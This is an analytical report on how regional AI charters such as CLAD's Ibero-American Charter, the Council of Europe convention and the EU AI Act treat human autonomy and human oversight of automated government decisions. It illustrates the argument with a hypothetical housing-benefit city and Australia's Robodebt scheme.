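# Human Autonomy and Human Oversight of AI in Government: How Regional Charters Limit Full Automation

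## Regional AI charters and the automated decisions they govern

A regional AI charter is a text on artificial intelligence (AI) that a group of states has agreed to. It can be a treaty, a binding law, a guide, a strategy or a list of principles. Since 2018, groups of states in Europe, Latin America and Iberia, Southeast Asia, Africa and the Islamic world have produced at least seven. Much of what they cover is ordinary government work, such as deciding who gets a benefit, which tax returns an inspector opens, where the police patrol and what a judge sees before ruling. Most provide for human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people monitor, correct, override or stop a system.

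CLAD's *Ibero American Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Service*, from 2023, is the text written most directly for public administration. CLAD is the Latin American Centre for Development Administration, through which governments in the region work together on how to run the state. Its members want humans to monitor AI systems instead of leaving them fully autonomous. They also want more automation, including of decisions, and count lower "human-related costs" among the gains. These aims are compatible up to a point that depends on which part of a decision the machine takes over.

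### How a public decision becomes automatic

A hypothetical city uses an AI system to decide 100,000 housing benefit claims a year. CLAD lists eligibility for government aid among its examples of algorithm-based decisions, along with medical diagnoses, court judgments, police patrol areas and the search for tax fraud. The city is the system's deployer because it uses the system, and the firm that built it is the provider. Each claim goes through four steps.

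1. Data come in. The applicant states income, rent, savings and who lives in the home, and the city's software adds what other public registers hold.
2. A rule or a model processes the data. The software either applies rules that people wrote (if income is below this line and rent above that one, pay so much) or runs a model that has learned patterns from past claims, for instance which ones later turned out to contain mistakes.
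3. An output comes out. It may be an amount, a yes or no, a risk score, a flag for closer checking or a draft letter.
4. The city issues a decision with legal effect. From then on the household either has a right to the money or has to appeal.

The risk score produced at step three, say 0.83, does not change anyone's rights, because it neither grants nor refuses help with the rent. Most of the argument about supervision concerns what happens between that score and the letter sent to the household.

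The systems used at step two vary a lot, and the differences affect what anyone can supervise. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes. In a hand-coded system, programmers write the rules. The benefit platforms of three US states, Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN, worked this way, and their failures typically came from wrongly coded rules, not from machine learning. A glass-box system learns its rules from data, but experts can still read them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model of this kind scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and an auditor can look up which factors raise a score.

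Even experts cannot usefully read the inside of a black-box system such as a deep neural network, so auditors have to test its behaviour from outside. General-purpose systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, are also black boxes. An outside company usually trains them on broad material before a public body adapts them. New York City's MyCity chatbot ran on such models, and its answers wrongly suggested that employers could take part of their workers' tips. The remaining class is AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as using software or sending messages, with little step-by-step instruction.

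Hand-coded rules can do harm even though people can read them. Rystrøm and colleagues give an example relevant to the city's work. A rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral, but may count against women who have taken maternity leave. Hand-coding also shifts administrative discretion, which is an official's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes based on the facts of a case. Programmers now make in advance, for everyone, the choices that caseworkers used to make one claim at a time. Scholars disagree about whether such systems are AI. CLAD's definition covers technology that uses data and algorithms to complete tasks "usually regarded as human", which is probably broad enough to include a plain benefit calculator.

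### In, on and out of the loop

In decision support, the system recommends, scores or ranks, and an official formally decides. A fully automated decision takes effect without a person having considered the individual case. People are in the loop when they decide each case, on the loop when they watch the system and can intervene, and out of the loop when they take no part in its operation. Moving from in the loop to out of the loop increases the system's autonomy, the degree to which it acts without a person deciding or approving each step.

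A city may be tempted to reduce human review because it saves staff time. Suppose the city closes 100,000 claims a year, or about 400 every working day. With a human in the loop, officials spend 15 minutes reading each claim, which takes 100 hours a day, or full-time work for about fourteen people. With a human on the loop, the system issues most decisions itself. Officials monitor the overall figures, open perhaps one claim in fifty and can halt the system if refusals suddenly jump. Reading those eight claims a day takes one person two hours. With humans out of the loop, the city saves those two hours as well, and an official first sees a claim when a household appeals.

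This saving leaves most of the system's errors unreviewed. If the system gets one claim in a hundred wrong, affecting 1,000 households a year, officials who open a random one in fifty claims will see about 20 of the wrongly decided ones. Officials who open every claim will see all 1,000, though they may not notice the mistakes.

Human oversight and full automation can coexist. In the on-the-loop version, the city has oversight because people monitor the system and can stop it. Yet 98 of every 100 decisions are fully automated, because they take effect without anyone having considered the claim. A government could meet a general demand for supervision this way and still leave nearly every household's case to the system.

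A decision can also be formally human but automated in practice. If an official approves 400 recommendations in a morning, the system counts as decision support on paper, but nobody has actually reviewed the cases. Meaningful human involvement therefore means review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. Even such a reviewer may seldom override the system because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

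Real arrangements do not always fit the categories of human in, on or out of the loop. On the US benefit platforms, caseworkers often reviewed sample outputs before finalisation, which puts them between in and on the loop. "Decision support" is also a loose category. Some researchers classify systems by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgement, but Rystrøm and colleagues object that a system that "suggests" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. Checking a score and checking several paragraphs are different tasks for an official.

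### Seven regional texts

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, started with the courts. Its European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, CEPEJ (2018), set out five principles for AI that processes court decisions and data. The addressees include legal-technology firms and the public bodies that design, deploy or regulate such tools. One demand is that judges remain able to depart from a system's result in light of the particular case.

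CLAD's governing council approved the Ibero-American Charter in Varadero, Cuba, on 20 November 2023, according to Criado (2024) in *Inteligencia Artificial en el Sector Público latinoamericano*. Participants in a CLAD congress in Buenos Aires had first mentioned the opportunities of public-sector AI in a declaration of November 2019. The charter is meant for Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra. (The English version has "civil service" where the Spanish has the broader *Administración Pública*.) It covers public bodies from national ministries to town halls, with special emphasis on the small authorities that have the fewest resources and are closest to citizens. The housing-benefit city is the kind of body its drafters had in mind, but it is not bound by the charter. The preamble recommends that member states act on the charter voluntarily, following their own constitutional practice.

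CLAD separates AI *in* public administration, where government agencies use AI, from AI *from* public administration, where government promotes or regulates AI in the rest of society. The Charter is mainly about the first. Criado considers this an advantage because many national strategies and the EU's AI Act concentrate on the rest of society and neglect the administration. Criado is not fully independent of the Charter, having run the survey of national officials that accompanied its drafting. The complaint also seems overstated for the AI Act, since public authorities that use AI count as deployers under it.

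Five more texts followed in 2024, two of them with legal weight. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was the first comprehensive regulation of AI, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). As an EU regulation, it directly binds public and private bodies in the member states. A Spanish town hall therefore has both the voluntary Ibero-American Charter and the binding AI Act to consider.

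The Council of Europe's second text, the Framework Convention on AI, is a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists eleven non-member states that took part in the drafting, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Under Article 3, each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so a city in a country bound by it could not avoid the treaty by handing its housing claims to a contractor. States have more discretion over the rest of the private sector, and Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial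 Intelligence*, connects the treaty's scope to the setting in which states negotiated it. The treaty is not yet in force. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that only the EU had ratified it by October 2026.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union took softer approaches to governing AI. ASEAN's Guide on AI Governance and Ethics is voluntary, and a 2025 extension covers generative AI, which produces text or images. The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted its Continental AI Strategy as a plan for social and economic development.

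The Riyadh Charter began in December 2022, when the Executive Council of the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) ordered a charter on AI and the metaverse covering education, science and culture. ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) criticizes earlier ethics texts for treating the AI systems of public institutions and private businesses alike, and ICESCO committed to separating the two. It includes human control over AI systems among the principles of governance. ICESCO and the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) launched the charter in Riyadh in September 2024. According to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025), all 53 member states approved it at an Executive Council session in Tunisia.

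| Text | Adopting body | Date | Legal force | Addresses public bodies specifically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Ethical Charter on AI in judicial systems | CEPEJ, Council of Europe | December 2018 | Non-binding principles | Yes, together with legal-technology firms and legal professionals |
| Ibero-American Charter on AI in public administration | CLAD | 20 November 2023 | Voluntary | Yes, at national, state and municipal level |
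| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | ASEAN | 2024, extended 2025 | Voluntary | No; for organisations in general, with advice to governments |
| Framework Convention on AI | Committee of Ministers, Council of Europe | 17 May 2024 | Treaty, binding on its parties once in force | Yes, and private actors working for them |
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council of the EU | 13 June 2024 | Binding law | Partly; covers public and private bodies, with some duties for public ones |
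| Continental AI Strategy | African Union | 2024 | Non-binding strategy | Partly; addresses governments mainly as policy-makers |
| Riyadh Charter | ICESCO's Executive Council, after a launch with SDAIA | Launched September 2024, approved early 2025 | Non-binding ethical framework | Partly; separates public from private uses |

How much legal force matters is debatable. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) studies 327 documents from four international forums, including ASEAN and the African Union, and concludes that what rules do matters more than the form they take. In its example, the EU relies on legal compliance to reduce bias in algorithms while ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users, and the outcomes can be similar. But the paper's evidence consists of policy papers and press releases, coded by theme with the help of a language model. This is much stronger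 evidence that the regions name the same problems than that they solve them equally well. A household that the city has wrongly refused can ask a court to enforce a binding rule, but it has little to sue on under a voluntary charter unless national law contains the same rule.

### Where the common vocabulary comes from

Much of the charters' wording is borrowed, often openly, and a large share comes from three global or European texts: the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group issued the same year, and the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence of UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency. CLAD's preamble repeats the OECD list (inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, accountability),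 and most of these items return among the Charter's own eleven principles. The preamble also cites the UNESCO Recommendation and a Commission White Paper. It does not name the expert group, but the headings of the Charter's principles recognisably use the language of the group's guidelines: human autonomy, traceability, auditability, and accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. ICESCO names all three sources as models, and the principles that ICESCO (2025) listed when it agreed with SDAIA to put the Riyadh Charter into practice also include transparency and explainability, reliability and safety, and accountability.

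The Framework Convention shares some of the same sources. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces a December 2023 draft in which one option for the preamble contained "human agency and oversight", "technical robustness and safety" and "privacy and data governance". These are the first three of the expert group's seven requirements, word for word and in the same order.

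The regions' agreement on human control is weaker evidence because these groups of states drew on the same three sources and did not reach their view independently. The regional additions are more informative. ICESCO added a principle of truth and authenticity, which suits an organisation concerned with knowledge but has less to do with paying benefits. CLAD added mostly administrative measures, such as a public register of government algorithms and a national authority to audit them, which a city with 100,000 claims to decide would notice first.

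## What the charters mean by human autonomy and control over data

Human autonomy is a person's ability to make their own choices and keep control over what affects them, including their data. It is the first of the Ibero-American Charter's eleven principles. CLAD took the heading from Europe but added an opening promise that users will control the data that public AI systems run on. No government could keep that promise in full.

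### The principle, clause by clause

In the Spanish text of CLAD's *Carta Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial en la Administración Pública*, the first of the principle's two sentences requires public bodies to guarantee that users can "at all times" keep control over the data a system uses and the context in which it uses them. Users must also remain able to change both the use and the context.

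When a household asks the hypothetical city for help with its rent, the data include its income, and the context is the setting in which the city uses that figure. The same figure could also end up in a tax inspection, a fraud score or a supplier's training data, and the household has very different reasons to care about each use. Control over context would let the household allow the use of its income for the benefit claim and refuse the other uses. The ability to change the use goes further, since the household could presumably agree to a fraud check in January and stop it in March.

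CLAD does not define "context". Elsewhere it states that systems should be proportionate to their context of use, which suggests the word means the purpose and setting of a particular use.

Under the second sentence, designers must build systems that increase, improve and strengthen human capacities. CLAD expects this to make people more independent of "third parties, including machines", and wants systems to leave as much room as possible for human choice. Greater capacity often doesn't bring greater independence, although the Spanish text connects the two with *con ello* ("thereby"), as if it always did. A caseworker who closes twice as many claims with the system's help is more capable but also more reliant on it, and after a few years may struggle to assess a difficult claim alone.

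It is also unclear who the third parties are. The city is the other party to the household's claim, so it is arguably not a third party. On a literal reading, the household gains independence from the software and the firm that supplied it, but not from the city, the body that can refuse the money. In a later passage on public services, CLAD's examples of third parties are businesses, civil society and citizens, which covers everyone outside the administration. That makes little sense in a principle meant to protect citizens. The drafters probably meant companies here but did not write that down.

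### Citizens or officials?

All of this assumes that the user is the household. The Spanish term, *personas usuarias*, could also describe the caseworker who uses the software, in which case the principle would apply to the caseworker instead of the household.

CLAD's own usage suggests that the user is the household. It writes of feedback from the *personas usuarias* of public services, and it promises users a part in designing and evaluating AI systems, through methods such as surveys and focus groups, so that citizens can help to shape policy. It usually calls officials *personal público*. Eight months earlier, the region's heads of state and government had used similar vocabulary in the *Carta Iberoamericana de Principios y Derechos en los Entornos Digitales* of the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB, 2023), a non-binding declaration of digital rights. Its chapter on digital government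 uses *personas usuarias* to mean people who use public services.

In its proposal for a public register of algorithms, CLAD lists users in the private sector alongside citizens dealing with the administration, so "user" may not simply be its word for a citizen who deals with the state. But the register is meant to let both groups learn the reasons for decisions that algorithmic systems make, which suggests that both are people affected by those decisions, not officials who operate the software.

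The argument for reading "users" as caseworkers is mostly practical. Only someone inside the city government can change which data a system uses, or limit a score to informing the decision on a claim rather than determining it. Elsewhere in the Charter, CLAD also wants public managers to control how their AI infrastructure develops. The Portuguese version uses *utilizadores*, the ordinary word for users of software, rather than *utentes*, a word for people who use a public service. This is only slight evidence, because *utilizadores* can cover both.

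The "user" in the Charter seems unlikely to be the city itself, since the principle concerns human autonomy. A lawyer might still read it that way, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used "user" for the organisation that runs a system, which the final law calls the "deployer", and Criado observes that the Charter's risk levels follow the European proposal.

The principle's effect depends on whether "users" means citizens or officials. If it means citizens, the principle gives the household a data right that it can invoke against the city. If it means officials, the principle protects their professional judgement. A caseworker who notices that the tax register still lists a job the applicant has lost could then disregard that entry. This would also help the household, but only through the caseworker's goodwill.

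However, the official reading is alarming as a rule about data, because it would let an official change the use and context of people's data at any time. That official could look up a neighbour's income or pass benefit files to the police, which data protection law exists largely to prevent. The reading also conflicts with the Charter's own privacy principle, in which CLAD asks for protocols on who can access personal data, how, for what purpose and in which circumstances.

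The wording and the consequences therefore both favor the citizen reading. The drafters' own explanation would be useful, but the overview of the principles by Criado, who worked with CLAD during the drafting, does not discuss human autonomy. It highlights accountability, fairness, the central place of people, and sustainability.

### What the translations change

CLAD's English version differs from the Spanish on several points that matter here. In the passage on the register, it merges the two groups into "users in the private and public sectors", so someone reading only the English would conclude that "user" covers everybody and miss the problem.

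The first principle also changed. The legal formula "provided, always, that" replaced "at all times", which shifts the emphasis from a lasting power to a condition for adopting a system. The margin for human choice became an "array of opportunities to choose", which is different. For example, a chatbot that offers an applicant ten ready-made answers supplies an array, but it may leave no room for the applicant to explain what they need to.

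The translators' worst error is rendering "autonomous" as "stand-alone". In ordinary English, a stand-alone device works without a connection to others. The Charter's sentence against complete autonomy thus becomes a demand that systems not be "fully stand-alone", and a careless reader might think the city could comply by connecting its benefit software to the tax register. The translation also reverses the meaning of a passage about future machines. The Spanish describes machines with capabilities that are autonomous from human beings, while the English describes machines "introducing stand-alone capabilities in human beings".

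The Portuguese version is much closer to the Spanish. The main difference in the first principle is that users control the data "in the context" of use rather than the context itself. This changes little in practice because, in the same sentence, CLAD kept the ability to modify the context.

### A person's autonomy, a machine's and a state's

Machines can have autonomy in the Charter too, and so can states. Some machine autonomy is part of what CLAD means by AI, since its definition mentions learning that people consider "autonomous and/or intelligent". CLAD then sets out four stages of development:

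- Internet AI, such as the recommendation systems of online platforms.
- Business AI, which looks for patterns in the databases that organisations have built up about people, or generates text, images and video.
- Perception AI, which takes in the physical world through sensors and smart devices.
- Autonomous AI, which CLAD in 2023 considered hypothetical. Machines would perceive, decide, create or even feel, and would help to shape the world independently of humans.

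CLAD contrasts this last stage with systems built for automation. In the housing-benefit city, software that issues refusals without any official reading the claim would count as merely automated under this scheme, even though its machine autonomy is high in the ordinary sense. The ordinary sense is more useful to a public office. CLAD also lists analysing, remembering, learning and anticipating among the abilities of the fourth stage. Much commercial software does these things in 2026, so the stage is a poor dividing line.

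The chapter on national strategies covers the state's autonomy. CLAD wants these strategies to strengthen a country's *autonomía algorítmica frente a terceros* (algorithmic autonomy from third parties). It also leaves this phrase undefined, but other provisions partly show what it means. Governments should monitor how independent public authorities are from private corporations when they create, develop, introduce and evaluate AI systems. They should build on open architectures, which leave public managers in control and favour no present or future supplier. CLAD welcomes partnerships with companies if strategic capabilities stay in public hands. It also wants the region to protect Spanish, Portuguese and its other languages as an asset of its own so that AI development does not neglect them, which is a further reason to build some models at home.

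For the city, this is mostly a question of contracts. Suppose a supplier hosts the benefit model, keeps its workings secret and stores five years of claims in a format that only the supplier's software can read. If refusals rise, the city needs the supplier's help to find out why. The city also can't move to a competitor without losing its records, which gives the supplier leverage when the contract comes up for renewal. With an open architecture, the city could export the claims, ask another firm to inspect the model and replace it if needed. Small municipalities probably need open architectures most, because they have the least bargaining power.

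The state's autonomy supports the citizen's up to a point. A city that cannot inspect its own system will have trouble correcting a household's data. But a government can be entirely independent of foreign companies and still leave its citizens with little control. If it builds its own fraud model on its own servers, it may know more about each household than any supplier did. The two aims can even conflict, because home-grown models need training data and the easiest source is the benefit, health and tax files the government already holds. The more it draws on those files to become independent, the less say people have over the context in which it uses their data.

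### How the other regions word it

CLAD's principle most closely resembles "respect for human autonomy" in the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group. Under those guidelines, people who interact with AI must keep full and effective self-determination, and systems should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them. Designers should augment and empower human skills and leave meaningful opportunity for human choice. The second sentence of CLAD's principle has the same two ideas in the same order, so it is very likely an adaptation. The expert group treats data under a separate heading, privacy and data governance. CLAD also has a privacy principle, but the Charter's own contribution is to put control over data at the start of its autonomy principle.

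CEPEJ's charter for courts shows one way to settle a question that CLAD left open, which is whom the principle of user control is for. Its principle, called "under user control", covers both court professionals and litigants and gives each group powers that suit its position. Judges and other professionals must be free to depart from a result and able to review the decisions and data behind it. Litigants must be told whether a tool's answer is binding and whether AI has already processed their case, and they may object so that a court hears them directly. If CLAD had made the same distinction, the caseworker would have power over the system and the household would have rights over its data.

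Under Article 7 of the Framework Convention, states must adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe describes autonomy as the capacity for self-determination, which includes making choices without coercion. For AI, the Council writes, this means individuals must have control over the "use and impact" of the technology in their lives, and AI must not reduce them to data points. The drafters considered autonomy especially relevant because AI systems can imitate and manipulate people.

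CLAD's control applies when data enter a decision, while the Council of Europe's extends to the result. A household could have perfect control over its data and still lose its benefit because of a badly written rule. Control over impact would extend to the rule, though one household could hardly exercise it alone. The Council of Europe also ties autonomy to democracy, which it says presupposes that individuals have agency (the capacity to form an opinion and act on it) and influence (the capacity to affect decisions that others make on their behalf). On that view, voters who get the city to change its benefit rule are also exercising control over AI.

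Article 7 is not much use to a household on its own, because the drafters deliberately kept the principles general, each state chooses how to carry them out within its own legal system, and the treaty leaves existing human rights obligations unchanged. Stoyanova argues, however, that the principles can guide the interpretation of human rights standards. A court hearing a privacy case might then use Article 7 to explain why a hidden risk score is serious.

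Autonomy was more prominent in an earlier draft of the treaty. The purpose clause in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) listed "human dignity and individual autonomy" before human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The adopted treaty's purpose clause includes only the last three. This looks like a modest demotion for autonomy, from an aim of the whole treaty to one principle among several.

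Charters outside Europe and Latin America place less emphasis on individual control. In the ASEAN Guide, human-centricity mainly means that AI should benefit people and protect them from harm. The Guide warns against designs that manipulate users, which protects their choices, but control over data is not central to the principle. A city could satisfy much of it by paying benefits correctly and quickly to people who have no idea how the system works. The African Union's strategy is also people-centred, but it focuses mainly on making AI serve African development, which is closer to CLAD's algorithmic autonomy than to CLAD's first principle.

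In the Riyadh Charter, ICESCO separates rules for AI systems, humans and institutions, and warns against confusing them, though some principles apply to more than one. The principles for ethical design include human dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity. Developers and users need virtues such as wisdom and competence. Ethical governance covers human control over AI, accountability and compensation for harm. This suggests that control is mainly for institutions to organise, and much less a power that each person holds. This may well be the most realistic arrangement of the seven, but it gives a household less to insist on.

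| Text | What autonomy or human-centredness means | Who holds the control |
|---|---|---|
| Ibero-American Charter (CLAD) | Control over data and context; independence from third parties | Users, most likely citizens |
| EU expert group's guidelines | Self-determination without coercion or manipulation | People who interact with AI |
| European charter for courts | Informed users who control their own choices | Legal professionals and litigants, with different powers |
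| Framework Convention (Council of Europe) | Self-determination; control over AI's use and impact | Individuals, through measures each state chooses |
| ASEAN Guide | Benefit to people and protection from harm | No particular group |
| African Union strategy | People-centred development | Mainly states |
| Riyadh Charter (ICESCO) | Human control as part of governance | Probably institutions |

### What a household can actually control

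A household that applies for housing benefit cannot withdraw its tax records, because the state holds them by law and no city could run an income test if applicants could delete the figures. The household can withdraw its claim, but then it loses the help with its rent, and the tax office still keeps the records. If the household needs the money, that choice is hardly free of coercion in the Council of Europe's sense.

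"Control at all times" therefore cannot mean a veto. CLAD more or less concedes this in its privacy principle, which requires public bodies to follow their own country's data protection rules. A household's control will depend on those rules and may be much greater in one member state than in another.

The region's digital rights declaration is more explicit about the limits of people's control over their data. Governments commit to obtaining people's informed consent to the processing of their data where national law requires it, which it often does not. SEGIB also records a commitment that people should not have to resubmit documents the administration already has. Most applicants would welcome that, but it means that offices pass data to each other and the household loses a chance to notice what it is handing over. People who cannot or do not want to use electronic channels should not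 be disadvantaged, so the household may apply on paper, though the city can still type the answers into the same system.

The remaining powers are narrower but worth having. Suppose the city pays the difference between a household's rent and 30% of its income. The rent is €700 a month and the income is €1,200, so the household should receive €340. But the tax register shows an income of €1,700 because it still includes a part-time job that ended last year. The city's software uses this figure and awards €190.

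Access comes first, because the household cannot dispute a number it has never seen. It needs to know that the city used €1,700 and that the figure came from the tax register. Correcting the figure is then worth €150 a month, or €1,800 a year. But the register must be corrected too, or the old job will reappear when the claim comes up for renewal. CLAD provides for this kind of administrative work. It recommends that governments set up data offices, which could issue guidance on tracing the origin of data and keeping them accurate and up to date.

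The risk score is harder to correct because the household never supplied it, and a score of 0.83 is not true or false in the way that an income is. The household can get wrong inputs corrected and ask the city to run the model again. If the inputs were already right, the household has nothing to correct and is objecting to the use of such a score at all.

That complaint is an objection. The household might accept that the city needs its income to work out the benefit, but object to a fraud model that uses its address. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in Spain and Portugal, gives some idea of how much control people have. A public body can usually process data without consent to carry out a task the law gives it, and people cannot have data deleted if the body needs them for that task. They may object to such processing, but the body can continue if it shows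 compelling grounds. The general right to object does not apply where a law requires the body to process the data. So the household can make the city justify the fraud model, but may well be unable to stop it.

Limits on reuse probably protect more people than any of these individual rights. If one household in a thousand objects to the fraud model, the city has to reconsider 100 cases out of 100,000. A law that bars the city from feeding benefit claims into the model covers every household, including those that have never heard of the model. Such a law is also the nearest practical equivalent to CLAD's control over context, although a legislature exercises that control instead of the user.

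The Ibero-American texts are also at their weakest on limits to reuse. In the digital rights declaration, governments merely noted an interest in addressing access to data for secondary uses, in the same sentence as digital inheritance. CLAD asks states to adapt their rules on the use and reuse of public data, but doesn't say whether to tighten or loosen them. This is a concern because CLAD also hopes that AI will expand governments' predictive capacity and personalise public services. That kind of prediction uses records that people provided for other purposes, so a government that took the first principle seriously would have to give up some of it.

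Individual rights also depend on what officials can do. The household can prove that the part-time job ended, but a city official must be able to replace €1,700 with €1,200 and recalculate the award. If the caseworker's software doesn't let anyone change the register's figure, the household may be entitled to a correction that nobody at the counter can make.

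## Why the charters refuse to leave public decisions to machines alone

CLAD wants to keep people in charge mainly because of mistakes such as a wrong household income on file, which an official needs to be able to correct. In section 4.1 of the Ibero-American Charter, CLAD says it wants humans to monitor AI systems, instead of leaving them completely autonomous, to minimise potential damage and remove situations of extreme risk.

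The demand is narrow. CLAD lists it among the minimum contents of national legislation, so it is advice to legislatures. It rules out only complete autonomy, and it applies to systems, not individual decisions. The housing-benefit city could therefore comply by keeping officials on the loop, supervising the system without approving each decision.

Both of CLAD's reasons are also about harm. In this passage, CLAD does not claim that people deserve a human decision or that only humans may exercise public power. Those arguments come from other sources and matter because an argument from harm depends on how well the machines perform. The best-documented case supporting the harm argument comes from Australia, which has signed none of the regional charters.

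### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the programme popularly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. The department wanted to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on a method called income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

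Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's figures came from employers and often covered a whole year. Averaging means dividing the year's total by 26 and using the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

An example with simplified benefit rules, in Australian dollars, shows how that goes wrong. An unemployed person receives $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. Someone is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $6,500. They then find a job at $2,000 a fortnight, stop claiming, and earn $26,000 by the end of the year.

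1. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight.
2. It applies that figure to the 13 fortnights on benefit, when the person earned nothing.
3. An income of $1,000 is $900 above the threshold, so the benefit should have been $450 lower, or $50.
4. The software reports an overpayment of 13 × $450 = $5,850.

The person owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't have a steady income. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The departments should have known this, because their own data already contradicted the assumption of stable incomes (Carney, 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

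The method was also unlawful. As a lawyer explains in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the department had to be satisfied that it had overpaid a person in a particular fortnight before it could claim money back, and an annual figure cannot show that. The department had used averaging before, but under Robodebt the average could be the only evidence.

Human checks had previously caught much of this. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog's overview of the inquiry's report. According to the passages reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, an officer examined the file, spoke to the recipient and could use legal powers to get information from the employer. Robodebt removed those steps, so the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed.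 Recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, if necessary with payslips from as far back as 2010. If they did not respond, the department could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds.

The purpose was to make as many interventions in a week as the department usually made in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. The department seems to have succeeded. *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party, gives a peak of 20,000 notices a week in 2017.

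The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, by Carney's figures, and the government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, about $2,200 a debt. The Australian Greens count 453,000 people, so the number affected is less certain than the amount of money. Some recipients went without food and some died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

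Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the scheme lasted three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members can reconsider government decisions, repeatedly struck down income averaging in individual cases during that time. The department kept using it for everyone else.

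A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Australia's prime minister repeated that day (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* states that automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did."

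Holmes was at least as critical of the humans who remained. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), the commission found little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. The ombudsman, the information commissioner's office, the government's legal services office and the tribunal did nothing effective to hinder the scheme. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review, published business rules and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

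Compensation took longer still. A first settlement in 2021 was worth $112 million, but it did not account for what the commission later uncovered. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $548.5 million, of which $475 million goes to about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. That brought the total cost to more than $2.4 billion. In September parliament passed a law to protect the payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The law mainly makes the compensation tax-free and stops it from counting as income when the government calculates a person's benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that claimants should have the money before the end of 2026.

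### A simple rule, applied correctly

Robodebt used no machine learning. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission's report describes a rigid system of business rules. The software always did what its designers wanted, and its averaging was simple division that anyone could do by hand.

A law confined to advanced AI could miss a scheme like Robodebt. One definition that Carney takes from an Australian Senate committee covers systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions "without explicit programming". Robodebt's averaging was explicitly programmed, so this definition excludes it. CLAD's broader definition would work better.

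A readable rule can still be unsafe. Robodebt's method was easy to follow, and experts could say exactly what was wrong with it. But the victims had no one inside the department who would listen to those experts and had the authority to stop the scheme.

The case partly supports human supervision. A compliance officer who rang the employer in the worked example would have learned that the person started work halfway through the year, and the debt would have disappeared. Across several hundred thousand cases, that is a strong argument for the old checks. But humans chose the unlawful rule and defended it for years. The official account of the scheme also counts an earlier manual programme as its first version, so employing people on the cases did not by itself make the debts lawful. I would tell the city's managers that a bad rule can spread very fast without case officers, though keeping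 them does not guarantee that anyone will repeal it.

### Correcting errors

The harm argument, in its general form, runs as follows.

1. Any system will get some public decisions wrong.
2. A person can recognise some of those mistakes from facts that the system lacks.
3. Correcting a mistake before the decision takes effect prevents harm.
4. Therefore a person should supervise the system.

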